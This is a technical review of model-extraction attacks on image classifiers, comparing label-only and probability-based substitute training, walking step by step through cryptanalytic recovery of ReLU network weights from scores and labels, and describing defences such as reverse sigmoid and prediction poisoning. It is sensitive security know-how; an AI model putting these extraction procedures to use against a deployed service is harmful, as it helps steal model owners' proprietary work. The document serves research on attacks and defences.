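With photographs as queries, switching from soft labels to hard labels lowered fidelity by 8 to 13 points for ten classes and 30 points for a hundred. Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern with Knockoff Nets, where hard labels lowered accuracy by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 23 on CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that 50,000 hard labels average 5,000 per class for ten classes but only 500 for a hundred, while each soft label provides information about every class.

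This is only a partial test, because CIFAR-100 is also the harder task and its classifier makes more mistakes. None of these papers separates the two effects, which an experimenter could do by merging the 100 classes into broader groups and repeating the attack on the same photographs.

Without probabilities, Jacobian-based augmentation also loses more accuracy in *HODA* (6 to 11 points) than in the comparison by Guo and colleagues (at most 3.3 points). *HODA* starts from 500 seed images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100, while the earlier comparison starts from 150. The earlier losses were probably small partly because the copies were too poor to get much worse.

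### How far the queries are from the task

A label-only attacker loses more when the queries are far from the target's task. In the direct test by Shafran and colleagues, the loss was 21 points when 1% of the queries were training images and the rest were random noise, and about one point when 10% were training images.

Results from other attacks fit this explanation. When Juuti and colleagues trained substitutes only on unaltered photographs from the target's own task, using probabilities instead of labels improved agreement by only 0 to 3 points. In the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, ActiveThief used 10,000 unrelated photographs and reached 77.3% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with probabilities and 64.2% with labels. With the same number of queries, InverseNet reached 77.8% with probabilities and 75.4% with labels. InverseNet may lose so little because it tries to reconstruct images like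 the target's training data, but the two attacks also differ in other ways.

The traffic-sign classifier of Atli and colleagues is an exception. ImageNet contains none of its classes, yet labels worked almost as well as probabilities. The target may have classified most of these photographs with high confidence, which would have made its soft labels nearly one-hot. The gap 2(1 − p₁) depends on the target's confidence, so distance from the task matters only if it lowers that confidence. Atli and colleagues do not report the target's confidence, so this explanation is untested.

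The choice of photographs may matter more to a label-only attacker. In *HODA*, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet photographs worked about equally well for copying the CIFAR-10 classifier when the attacker received probabilities, but Tiny ImageNet gave 4.5 points more fidelity when the attacker received only labels. Its greater variety may have produced a more useful set of labels, though *HODA* does not test this.

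### Making up the loss with more queries

An attacker can compensate for missing probabilities by sending more images. On CIFAR-10, ActiveThief reached 78.4% fidelity with 30,000 hard labels, slightly higher than with 10,000 soft labels, so one soft label was worth about three hard ones. With 120,000 hard labels, it reached 85.0%. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments with linear classifiers, one soft label was worth 50 to 100 hard ones. Their attacker could recover a simple classifier almost perfectly, whereas ActiveThief's copies were far from perfect with either kind of label.

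The evidence is mixed on whether the loss shrinks as the budget grows. Sucholutsky and colleagues' count of comparisons suggests that probabilities should help most when images are few. However, Orekondy and colleagues found that labels gave 76% to 84% of the accuracy at every budget they tried. Juuti and colleagues found that the advantage of probabilities for making adversarial examples increased with the number of images. With five digits per class, about 20% of untargeted examples fooled the MNIST target whether the substitute had learned from labels or probabilities, and a difference appeared only with more digits.

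### Accuracy, agreement and adversarial examples

The size of the loss also depends on how the experimenter measures the copy. Juuti and colleagues scored the same substitutes for both agreement and transferability, which makes this a direct test. At 50 photographs per class, the shares of adversarial examples that fooled the target were:

| Target and type of example | Labels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
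| MNIST, chosen class | 16% | 20% |
| MNIST, any wrong class | 48% | 65% |
| Traffic signs, chosen class | 25% | 35% |

For traffic signs, adversarial examples meant to cause any misclassification already succeeded 91% of the time when the attacker had few photographs and only labels. This left little room for improvement, and adding probabilities raised the success rate by at most 4 percentage points.

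On MNIST, probabilities hardly changed agreement but raised untargeted transferability by 17 points. This is probably because most test digits lie far from any decision boundary, so a copy can classify them correctly even if its boundaries are slightly wrong. An adversarial example, however, has to cross the target's boundary, and probabilities show how close a digit is to it. Juuti and colleagues did not measure where the boundaries were, so their results support this explanation but do not prove it.

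When a service returns only labels, an attacker with suitable photographs may lose very little if they want a working copy of the model, but can lose much more if they want to use the copy to prepare adversarial examples.

### Which predictions the copy reproduces

Two copies with the same fidelity can match the target on different images. One may repeat its correct predictions, while the other also repeats some of its mistakes. To separate the two, Oliynyk and colleagues introduced joint accuracy, the share of test images that both models classify correctly:

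joint accuracy = #{i : f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) = yᵢ} / N

From this they calculate how much of the target's behaviour the copy has learned:

share of correct predictions copied = joint accuracy / target's accuracy

share of mistakes copied = (fidelity − joint accuracy) / (1 − target's accuracy)

They ran 180 label-only attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. One was SimpleNet, a small network trained from scratch. The other two were the ResNet-34s from the earlier comparison, one trained from scratch and one pretrained. In the strongest attacks, the substitute had the target's architecture and was trained on 45,000 of the target's own training images. Both ResNet-34 substitutes were pretrained.

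The ResNet-34 trained from scratch misclassified 639 of the 10,000 test images. Its copy had a joint accuracy of 92.15%, an accuracy of 96.67% and a fidelity of 93.50%. The copy therefore repeated 9,350 − 9,215 = 135 of the mistakes and corrected 9,667 − 9,215 = 452. It gave a different wrong answer for the remaining 52. The same calculation for all three targets gives:

| Target (own accuracy) | Correct predictions copied | Mistakes | Repeated | Corrected | Different wrong class |
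|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet (91.76%) | 94.8% | 824 | 359 | 325 | 140 |
| ResNet-34, from scratch (93.61%) | 98.4% | 639 | 135 | 452 | 52 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained (97.14%) | 98.2% | 286 | 147 | 112 | 27 |

The copies reproduced 95% to 98% of the targets' correct predictions but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. This benefits the attacker, since correcting a target's mistake makes the copy more useful. The copy of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch was 3 points more accurate than its target.

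Additional labels mostly helped the copies to match correct predictions. In the next table, each cell gives the share of correct predictions copied and then the share of mistakes copied:

| Target | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 52% / 28% | 83% / 43% | 95% / 44% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 82% / 32% | 95% / 31% | 98% / 21% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 83% / 42% | 94% / 50% | 98% / 51% |

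For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the share of the target's mistakes that the copy repeated fell as the attacker sent more queries. The copy was becoming more accurate than the target. At 45,000 queries it made only 333 mistakes, so it could have repeated at most 333 of the target's 639.

Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that a substitute repeats more of the target's mistakes if the two were trained in similar ways. Their results partly support this. A pretrained ResNet-34 substitute repeated 51% of the pretrained target's mistakes, but only 19% to 21% of the mistakes of the two targets trained from scratch. However, a SimpleNet substitute trained from scratch repeated 44% to 48% of the mistakes of all three targets. It made about 1,000 mistakes of its own, so more of them may have matched the target's by coincidence.

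The attacker's choice of images also affects which predictions the copy learns. With a pretrained ResNet-18 substitute, 45,000 queries and the ResNet-34 trained from scratch as the target, the shares were:

| Query images | Correct predictions copied | Mistakes copied | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's training images | 97.7% | 29.9% | 93.4% |
| CINIC-10 photographs of the same ten classes | 92.8% | 43.2% | 89.6% |
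| Images from Stable Diffusion | 80.1% | 36.6% | 77.3% |

The target's own training images gave the highest fidelity, but the copy trained on CINIC-10 repeated more of the target's mistakes. The other two targets showed the same pattern, although the difference was small for the pretrained one. This is probably because a classifier labels almost all its own training images correctly, so its answers contain few mistakes for the copy to learn. It makes more mistakes on unfamiliar photographs, and the attacker trains the copy on those mistakes.

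### Whether the target's accuracy limits fidelity

Let a be the target's accuracy, c the share of its correct predictions that the copy reproduces, and w the share of its mistakes. Then

fidelity = a·c + (1 − a)·w

A copy that reproduces all of the target's correct predictions and none of its mistakes has a fidelity equal to the target's accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore describe the target's accuracy as a bottleneck. In their attacks with matching architectures, fidelity never exceeded that accuracy.

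Fidelity tends to be lower than the target's accuracy, a, but it is higher whenever the copied mistakes outnumber the correct predictions that the copy misses. When Oliynyk and colleagues copied SimpleNet with a ResNet-34 in a label-only attack, fidelity was 91.95%, just above the target's accuracy of 91.76%. In their comparison of published attacks, a label-only attack by Pape and colleagues has 94.09% fidelity to a target with 93.70% accuracy.

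They also conclude that strong attackers can copy a more accurate target more faithfully. With pretrained ResNet-34 substitutes, fidelity was 93.5% for the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch and 96.8% for the pretrained one. These targets also differ in training, so accuracy may not be the only cause. With SimpleNet as the substitute, fidelity was slightly lower for the more accurate target (90.3% compared with 91.4%). With generated images as queries, it was 51.0% compared with 68.3%.

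A network can also reach high fidelity without copying the target. Jagielski and colleagues trained some networks on the true ImageNet labels instead of the target's answers. The larger of their two designs, trained on all the images, had a fidelity of 95.1% by their five-class measure. Training it on the target's probabilities raised this to 96.2%. Experimenters need such a baseline to know how much an attacker has gained from the target.

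### Hard images

Copies are most likely to fail on images that were hard for the target to learn. *HODA* measures this hardness by saving the target at several points during training and classifying each image with every saved version. An image's hardness is the number of the first version after which its predicted class stays the same. For example, if versions 0 to 4 label an image "dog", "cat", "dog", "dog" and "dog", its hardness is 2. The calculation does not use the true label.

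In one test, *HODA* saved a CIFAR-10 target classifier after each of 100 passes through the training data. For 41% of the test images, the predicted label stopped changing within the first ten passes, and 99.9% of those predictions were correct. For another 7%, the label stopped changing only in the last ten passes, and 55% of those predictions were correct. The target's mistakes are therefore concentrated among images whose predicted label kept changing until late in training.

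The same images tend to be hard for different networks. Hardness scores from different network designs correlated at about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on CIFAR-100. Scores from two separately trained ResNet-18s correlated about as strongly, at 0.78 and 0.69. The attacker cannot calculate the target's scores without saved versions of the target, but could estimate them by training another classifier for the same task.

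In a related result, Jagielski and colleagues found that fidelity was easiest to achieve on the most typical members of each class. Together, the two results suggest that copies miss so many of the target's mistakes because a small difference in training can change the answer on a hard image. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

The attacker's queries also tend to be hard for the target, whether they are altered images or photographs from another collection. Most CIFAR-10 test images, for instance, are easy for a CIFAR-10 classifier but hard for a CIFAR-100 classifier. A detector in *HODA* uses this difference. With 11 saved versions of the target, it identified every simulated attacker on the two CIFAR tasks after 100 queries and raised false alarms for 0.02% of ordinary users. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the false-alarm rate rose to 5.3% when ordinary users sent photographs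 of the same classes from a different collection.

### The effect of random training

Some of the target's predictions depend on chance. Jagielski and colleagues tested how much this matters on Fashion-MNIST, where the attacker had the target's exact training set and procedure. They trained ten copies in each of four conditions, which differed in whether the copy used the target's random starting weights and its random order of training images. The table gives fidelity on three kinds of input:

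| What the copy shared with the target | Test images | Adversarial examples | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Data order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

In the first row, GPU arithmetic was the only remaining source of differences between the copies. An attacker would not normally know the starting weights or the data order, and Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an attacker without this knowledge cannot exceed about 93.4% fidelity.

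That figure is specific to this task and training procedure, not a general maximum. The classifiers were about 90% accurate, so they could disagree on many images. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 96.8% on CIFAR-10 with labels alone, from a target that made far fewer mistakes. The copies disagreed with the target on about a third of the adversarial examples, which is a worse result for an attacker doing reconnaissance.

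### Whether probabilities help to copy mistakes

Equation solving copies a simple classifier's mistakes along with its correct predictions. The evidence that probabilities help an attacker copy a deep network is indirect. Oliynyk and colleagues used only labels, and none of the experiments that compare probabilities with labels reports joint accuracy for both.

Their accuracy and fidelity scores still contain some information. Both scores include the images that the two models classify correctly, so subtracting one from the other leaves

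fidelity − accuracy = (mistakes repeated − mistakes corrected) / N

The difference is therefore a lower limit on the share of test images where the copy repeats the target's mistake. In *HODA*, the target CIFAR-100 classifier misclassified 23.6% of the test images. For the copy made with Tiny ImageNet photographs, the difference was 4.5 points with probabilities and 1.7 with labels, so the copy repeated at least 19% of the target's mistakes with probabilities and at least 7% with labels. Probabilities may have helped the copy learn more of the mistakes, but both figures are minimums, and the true shares could be closer together.

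In another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, a copy trained on probabilities also exceeded the supposed limit. They used MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that guesses labels for images the attacker has not sent to the target. With 4,000 queries drawn from a house-number classifier's training images, the copy reached 97.61% fidelity, compared with the target's accuracy of 97.36%. Some label-only copies have exceeded their targets' accuracy by similar amounts, so this result does not show that the probabilities were responsible.

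Soft labels can also leave individual predictions uncertain. Baltz and colleagues ran two attacks on classifiers of census records, and in one of them the copy learned from the target's probabilities. They then made variants of each copy by switching off some of its units. Across both attacks, when few units were off, even the most divergent variant disagreed with its copy about only 4% to 5% of people on an employment task and almost nobody on a task about moving house. But at least one of the 5,000 variants gave a conflicting prediction for 28% to 65% of people on the first task and 40% to 100% on the second. The variants show how easily a copy's predictions change, but they do not measure the effect of random starting weights because they are not separate training runs.

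A direct test would need two sets of copies that differ only in whether they were trained on soft or hard labels, with several training runs in each set. The experimenter could then check whether the difference in the share of copied mistakes is larger than the variation between runs. Jagielski and colleagues instead tried to calculate the target's weights from its answers, because they had concluded that a trained copy cannot match the target perfectly.

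## Recovering the weights themselves

An attacker can also try to calculate a network's weights instead of training a substitute. Equation solving recovers a linear classifier from a few precise probabilities, and this method extends it to networks with hidden layers. A network of ReLU neurons consists of linear pieces, and the attacker can work out the weights from the places where the pieces meet.

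### A network made of linear pieces

A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose a classifier for two-pixel images has two hidden neurons, A and B, and calculates a score from them:

A = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = max(0, 2 − x₁ − 3x₂)

score = 3A − B + 1

The label is 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. The score is the log-odds of class 1, so an attacker who sees the unrounded probability can calculate the score from it.

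Near (0, 0), A is off and B is on, so the score is x₁ + 3x₂ − 1. Once the image crosses the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1, A is on too, and the score becomes 7x₁ + 6x₂ − 4. The slope changes only where a neuron switches on or off.

### Reading the weights from scores

To find such a place, the attacker keeps x₂ at 0 and raises x₁ in small steps:

| x₁ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
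| Score | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The slope in x₁ is 1 up to 0.5 and 7 after it. Small steps in x₂ show that the slope in that direction changes from 3 to 6. The change is therefore (6, 3). This equals A's weights, (2, 1), multiplied by 3, the weight the score gives to A. Since A's total is zero at (0.5, 0), its bias on the same scale must be −3.

The attacker doesn't need the true scale, because a neuron with weights (6, 3) and bias −3 has the same effect as A if the score adds its output once instead of three times. But the attacker does need to know which side of the line turns the neuron on. The functions max(0, 6x₁ + 3x₂ − 3) and max(0, 3 − 6x₁ − 3x₂) have weights and biases of opposite sign, so each is on where the other is off, yet both produce the same change of slope along the same line. Researchers call the weights without this overall sign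 the neuron's signature.

With one hidden layer, the slope at a single point can determine the signs. The attacker finds B's signature in the same way, then calculates the slope that each of the four combinations of signs would give near (0, 0): (0, 0), (1, 3), (−6, −3) and (−5, 0). The measured slope is (1, 3), so only the second combination fits.

Jagielski and colleagues developed the first practical attack of this type, for networks with one hidden layer. It requires outputs in double precision, about 16 significant digits.

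### Deeper networks

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the approach to several hidden layers in 2020. Their attacker recovers the first layer, uses it to calculate the inputs to the second, and continues layer by layer. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2020 attack recovered 100,480 parameters (weights and biases) from a network with one hidden layer, using about 3 million queries. The largest recovered networks with two or three hidden layers had only 4,020 parameters, and all of these networks were trained on random numbers. Finding the signs was the main obstacle, because the attacker had to try up to 2ⁿ combinations for a layer of n neurons.

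*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a test on one neuron at a time. The attacker starts at a point where the neuron switches between off and on, and takes a small step to each side. In the example, a step of (0.02, 0.01) from (0.5, 0) raises the score by 0.20, while the opposite step lowers it by 0.05. The larger change suggests that A is on in the first direction.

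Other neurons can outweigh the one under test, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues repeated the test at 200 points and took a majority vote. Foerster and colleagues found that about 15 points were enough. More votes rarely helped with the difficult neurons, whose weights resemble those of others in the same layer. Foerster's team recovered an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. Finding signatures had become the slower step and took most of that time.

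### Why labels hide the switching points

An attacker who sees only the bottom row of the table learns that the label changes between 0.5 and 0.6. Bisection locates the change at about 0.571, where the score crosses zero. Neuron A switches at 0.5, but the label is 0 on both sides of that point, so the attacker can't detect the switch from the labels along this path.

The switch does affect the shape of the decision boundary, which is straight within each linear piece and can bend only where a neuron switches. In the example, the boundary follows the line x₁ + 3x₂ = 1 while A is off and the line 7x₁ + 6x₂ = 4 while A is on. The two lines meet at (0.4, 0.2), on A's switching line.

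The attacker can measure the boundary's direction with labels. Starting from the boundary point (0.25, 0.25), raising x₁ by 0.03 changes the label to 1, and lowering x₂ by 0.01 brings the image back to the boundary. The score's slopes along x₁ and x₂ are therefore in the ratio 1 to 3. Past the bend, the same measurement gives a ratio of 7 to 6.

With scores, the attacker would subtract one pair of slopes from the other to get A's weights. Labels give only the ratio within each pair, so the attacker can't tell (1, 3) from (2, 6). Subtracting (1, 3) from (7, 6) gives the correct weights, (6, 3), but subtracting (2, 6) gives (5, 0).

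One bend therefore gives only one point on A's switching line. If the boundary crossed that line again at, say, (0.1, 0.8), the attacker could draw the line through both points and read off the ratio of the weights and the bias. This small network has only one crossing, but a larger one usually has more. For images with 3,072 pixel values, two suitable bends are enough to recover the signature of a neuron in the first layer. Deeper neurons need more bends, because many of their inputs are zero at any given bend.

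### The first label-only attack

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack to recover all the parameters of ReLU networks from labels. It assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any real numbers as input, and that the network calculates in 64-bit precision and distinguishes only two classes.

The attacker collects many points on the decision boundary and measures the boundary's direction at each. The direction depends on which neurons are on, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker therefore tries different assignments of neurons to boundary points, solves the resulting linear equations for the weights, and keeps the solution whose labels best match the target's.

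This trial and error limits the attack to tiny networks. For n hidden neurons in k layers, the calculation takes about n × 2^(n² + n + k) steps. Going from four neurons to eight in one layer multiplies the work by about 9 quadrillion. The experiments used networks with at most four hidden neurons, though one had 100,489 parameters because its input had 25,120 values.

Chen, Dong and colleagues attacked classifiers of real images that had two hidden neurons and separated pairs of classes, such as 0 from 1 in MNIST or cats from birds in CIFAR-10. Each attack took 1.1 to 5.1 million queries. Precision depended on how closely the bisection approached the decision boundary. For an untrained network with 8,201 parameters, reducing the bisection error from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ lowered the largest parameter error from 0.0007 to 0.000005 and raised the number of queries only from 10.5 to 11.9 million.

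### Following the boundary from bend to bend

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, removed the trial and error by using the bends directly. They kept the assumptions about architecture, inputs and precision, but allowed any number of classes. The attack has five steps:

1. Use bisection between two inputs with different labels to find a point on the decision boundary.
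2. Move along the boundary until it bends.
3. Measure its direction on both sides of the bend, with one bisection for nearly every pixel value.
4. Sort the bends into groups that belong to the same neuron, by checking whether they can lie on one switching surface.
5. Calculate the signature from each group, find the signs, and repeat for the next layer.

To find a neuron's sign, the attacker starts at a bend the neuron causes in the boundary and walks along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. Later neurons generally change faster on the side where the first neuron is active, so the next bend tends to come sooner there. The difference is small, so the attacker needs a vote over 100 to 1,000 bends for each neuron.

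The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers, 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. Carlini and colleagues recovered all the signs and usually recovered the weights to at least 18 bits of precision. On a 256-core machine, the signatures took about 16 hours and the signs about 8.5. They report the number of bends the attack needed instead of the number of queries. A few thousand bends were enough for early layers, but later layers could require millions, partly because some neurons are rarely on.

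These results come from a proof of concept that an outside attacker couldn't run. To save time, the researchers calculated the boundary's direction from the target's own weights, and they attacked each layer as if they had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly. The 16 hours also exclude the grouping in step 4, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that a simple version of this step would take weeks.

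Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, give a much higher estimate. They timed the original grouping method on 200 bends and estimated that 100,000 bends would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for the first layer of a network of the same size. This is an extrapolation by researchers proposing a faster method, but it shows how much of the work the original run times omit. Their own method calculates an approximate signature from each bend and compares the signatures, which is much faster than testing every pair of bends. It recovered the first layer's signatures in 6.4 hours, though they too used the target's weights to find the bends.

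### Attacks from the outside

"Polynomial" in the title of Carlini and colleagues' paper means that the resources the attack needs grow as a power of the network's size, which is much slower than exponential growth. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute this for deep networks in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They found that some neurons can make the number of queries grow exponentially with depth. For example, a neuron that is on for every input never switches, so it never causes a bend. They proposed recovering such neurons through their effect on the next layer.

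The same three researchers then used only labels to carry out the full attack on trained networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. Carlini and colleagues had meanwhile added a label-only demonstration to their own paper, but its target was an artificial network with specially constructed weights that make the signs easier to find.

Ito and colleagues find the signs without further queries. When a neuron is on, its weights contribute to the boundary's direction, which therefore tends to line up more closely with those weights than when the neuron is off. In the two-pixel example, the cosine of the angle between A's weights, (2, 1), and the boundary's slopes is 0.71 when A is off and 0.97 when it is on. A single bend can give the wrong sign, so the attacker combines about 50. Deeper layers also require a correction because the earlier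 layers distort the angles.

They compared the two sign tests on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using exact data on 50 bends per neuron for both. The new test got 506 of 510 signs right, and the older test, which walks along the boundary, got 337. The older test needs more than 50 bends per neuron, so the comparison shows how many fewer bends the new test needs, but not how accurate the older one can become.

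Noise and wrongly grouped bends make the full attack harder. Bends caused by a neuron in the next layer can look as if they belong to the current one. To catch this, the attacker predicts where else the supposed neuron would bend the boundary and checks whether it does. The results for networks with hidden layers of 16 neurons were:

| Target | Hidden layers | Queries | Time to calculate signatures | Same label as the target |
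|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 25 seconds | 98.48% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 66 minutes | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 2.5 minutes | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 47 minutes | 99.74% |

With each neuron's weights rescaled to length 1, the largest distance between the recovered and true weights in a hidden layer was less than 0.00001. The attack used nearly all its queries to find the bends.

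The last column shows agreement on 100,000 random-noise inputs. Ito and colleagues didn't measure agreement on digits or clothing. They also left out neurons that were on for at most 1% of noise inputs, and some of these might be on more often for real images. Fidelity on real images could therefore be lower than the figures in the table.

### Convolutional networks

The networks discussed so far are fully connected, meaning every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers instead, which apply one small set of weights, called a kernel, at many positions in the image. This helps the attacker in one respect, because bends caused at different positions all provide information about the same kernel. Pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values by their maximum or average, complicate the attack.

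Chen, Tang and colleagues used the shared weights to attack a max-pooling version of LeNet-5, a small, early convolutional network, using only its output labels. They recovered both convolutional layers in 12.7 hours with 2.1 billion queries, and the largest parameter error was about 10⁻¹¹. An earlier attack on the same layers used raw scores and needed about 165 million queries, roughly one-thirteenth as many, but the two attacks also differ in method.

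To get a working copy of LeNet-5, the attacker must recover its fully connected layers as well as its convolutional ones. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, try to extract the whole network, also using only labels. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses another restriction, the need to know the architecture beforehand.

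### What each kind of answer leaves undetermined

No attacker can identify the exact weights of a ReLU network from its outputs alone. The outputs don't determine the scale of each neuron's weights or the order of the neurons in a layer. A neuron that is never on has no effect on any output, so an attacker can't recover its weights either.

| Output channel | What the attacker can recover | What remains undetermined |
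|---|---|---|
| Logits | The network's function | The order and scale of the neurons, and neurons that are never on |
| Full probabilities | The differences between the logits | Also, anything that the network adds equally to all logits |
| Labels | The decision boundaries | Also, the overall scale of the logits, and switches that don't affect the boundary |

Neuron B in the two-pixel example illustrates the last entry. It switches off along the line x₁ + 3x₂ = 2, but the score there is always at least 1, so the decision boundary never comes near this line. Replacing −B + 1 in the score with x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 would leave every label the same, so only an attacker with precise scores can tell that B switches off. A copy with this replacement would be wrong about the target's confidence where B is off.

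Even logits don't guarantee full recovery. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some two-layer networks of width 3k take about pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values a pixel can have. Such a network can output zero everywhere except in a tiny region, which the attacker must find by guessing. With 256 values per pixel and a width of 30, that is about 10²⁴ queries. They also showed that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with all the weights. Practical attacks therefore have to assume that the target isn't one of these hard cases, which is reasonable for an ordinarily trained network.

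### Compared with training a substitute

Attackers have copied much larger and more accurate classifiers by training substitutes than by recovering weights. ResNet-34, a common target for training-based attacks, has about 21 million parameters, many convolutional layers and connections that skip layers, and it usually classifies more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The fully connected network that Carlini and colleagues attacked had less than a twentieth as many parameters and was 52% accurate. The trained networks that Ito and colleagues recovered without access to their internals had about 14,000 parameters.

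Recovering weights also takes far more queries than training a substitute. At the prices Orekondy and colleagues found, the 5.3 billion queries for the smaller MNIST network would cost $5 million to $11 million. Pal and colleagues used 30,000 labels to train a substitute that agreed with a different MNIST classifier on 98% of test digits.

Precision is probably the hardest requirement to meet in practice. The attacker must change pixel values by tiny fractions, but an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels for each value. Services that accept only such files would block the fine bisection that label-only attacks depend on. Score-based attacks have the same problem with inputs and also need scores returned with many digits. Physical access to the device removes some of the other limits. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone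 and colleagues, 2024) showed this by combining labels with electromagnetic measurements.

An attacker who recovers the weights needs no images and gets a copy that still agrees with the target on inputs far from the training data. The Fashion-MNIST networks that Ito and colleagues recovered from labels agreed with their targets on more than 99% of noise inputs, while the copies that Jagielski and colleagues trained for the same task agreed on at most 66% of random-pixel inputs. This matters most for reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to know how the target behaves on unusual inputs.

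### Combining the two approaches

Some attackers use recovered parameters to improve a trained substitute. Jagielski and colleagues combined direct recovery with training and improved both accuracy and fidelity. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) also combines the two. The attacker doesn't need to recover every weight correctly, since training can adjust any that are wrong.

MEBooster, another method that combines parameter estimates with a trained substitute, has a reported fidelity gain of up to 58.10%. The percentage alone doesn't show how good the copies became. If fidelity started at 40%, a relative gain of that size would raise it to about 63%, while a gain of 58.10 percentage points would raise it to about 98%.

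## Truncated and altered probabilities as a defence

Attackers who recover weights from scores need the scores to many exact digits, and those who train a substitute model usually do better with probabilities than with labels. The owner of a classifier can make both attacks harder by returning only labels, which takes no extra computation and never changes a prediction.

However, customers use the probabilities. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that acts only when the classifier's confidence passes a threshold. The vehicle could not apply that threshold if the service returned only labels.

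Withholding probabilities may also make theft harder to prove. Some owners watermark a classifier by training it to give unusual answers to a secret set of images. If a rival's model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that existing watermarks weaken when the attacker trains the copy on labels.

For these reasons, researchers have looked for ways to keep sending probabilities while making them less useful to an attacker.

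### Reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues proposed an early defence of this kind in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*. It replaces each probability yⱼ with

ŷⱼ = a × (yⱼ − β(s(γ s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½))

Here s(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the sigmoid function, and its inverse s⁻¹(y) gives the log-odds. The owner sets the strength β and the shape γ, and the factor a rescales the results to add up to 1. Before this rescaling, the formula lowers probabilities above one half and raises those below it.

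With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the answer for the cat photograph changes as follows:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.702 | 0.258 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Altered probabilities | 0.564 | 0.236 | 0.095 | 0.105 |

The label is still "cat", but "truck" now ranks above "fox". An attacker can't simply reverse the formula, because two different true probabilities can give the same altered value. The change also affects customers, since a program that accepts only predictions above 0.6 would now reject this one.

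Lee and colleagues report that the defence lowers the copy's accuracy by at least 20% or forces the attacker to send up to 64 times more queries. The 20% was partly a design target, because they searched for settings that achieved that drop and then picked the one that distorted the answers least. They measured the drop against an attacker who trains on the altered probabilities.

The 64-fold figure matches a test on an undefended MNIST classifier, in which an attacker with probabilities reached 97% agreement using 300 images and a label-only attacker reached 96% using 19,200. It therefore describes how many more images an attacker needs when using only labels, which the researchers regard as the attacker's best remaining option.

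### Prediction poisoning

In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy and colleagues tried to disrupt the copy's training more directly. When an attacker trains on an image with probabilities y, the weights move in the direction Gᵀy. G is a table with one row for each class, which holds the gradient of that class's log-probability with respect to the copy's weights. The defence looks for altered probabilities ỹ that

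maximise the angle between Gᵀỹ and Gᵀy, subject to |ỹ₁ − y₁| + … + |ỹₖ − yₖ| ≤ ε

The limit ε sets how far the returned probabilities may move from the model's original output, and the largest possible distance is 2. The owner can't see the attacker's copy, so the defence calculates G on a stand-in network with random weights. It tries each one-hot vector, picks the one that turns the gradient farthest, and mixes as much of it into the original output as ε allows.

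Suppose the true probabilities for cat, dog and fox are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the defence picks "fox". With ε = 0.5, the service returns 0.44, 0.26 and 0.30, which leaves the label as "cat". With ε = 1, it returns 0.28, 0.17 and 0.55, which changes the label to "fox". Orekondy and colleagues call this defence MAD, short for maximising angular deviation. They also tested a version, MAD-argmax, that never changes the top class.

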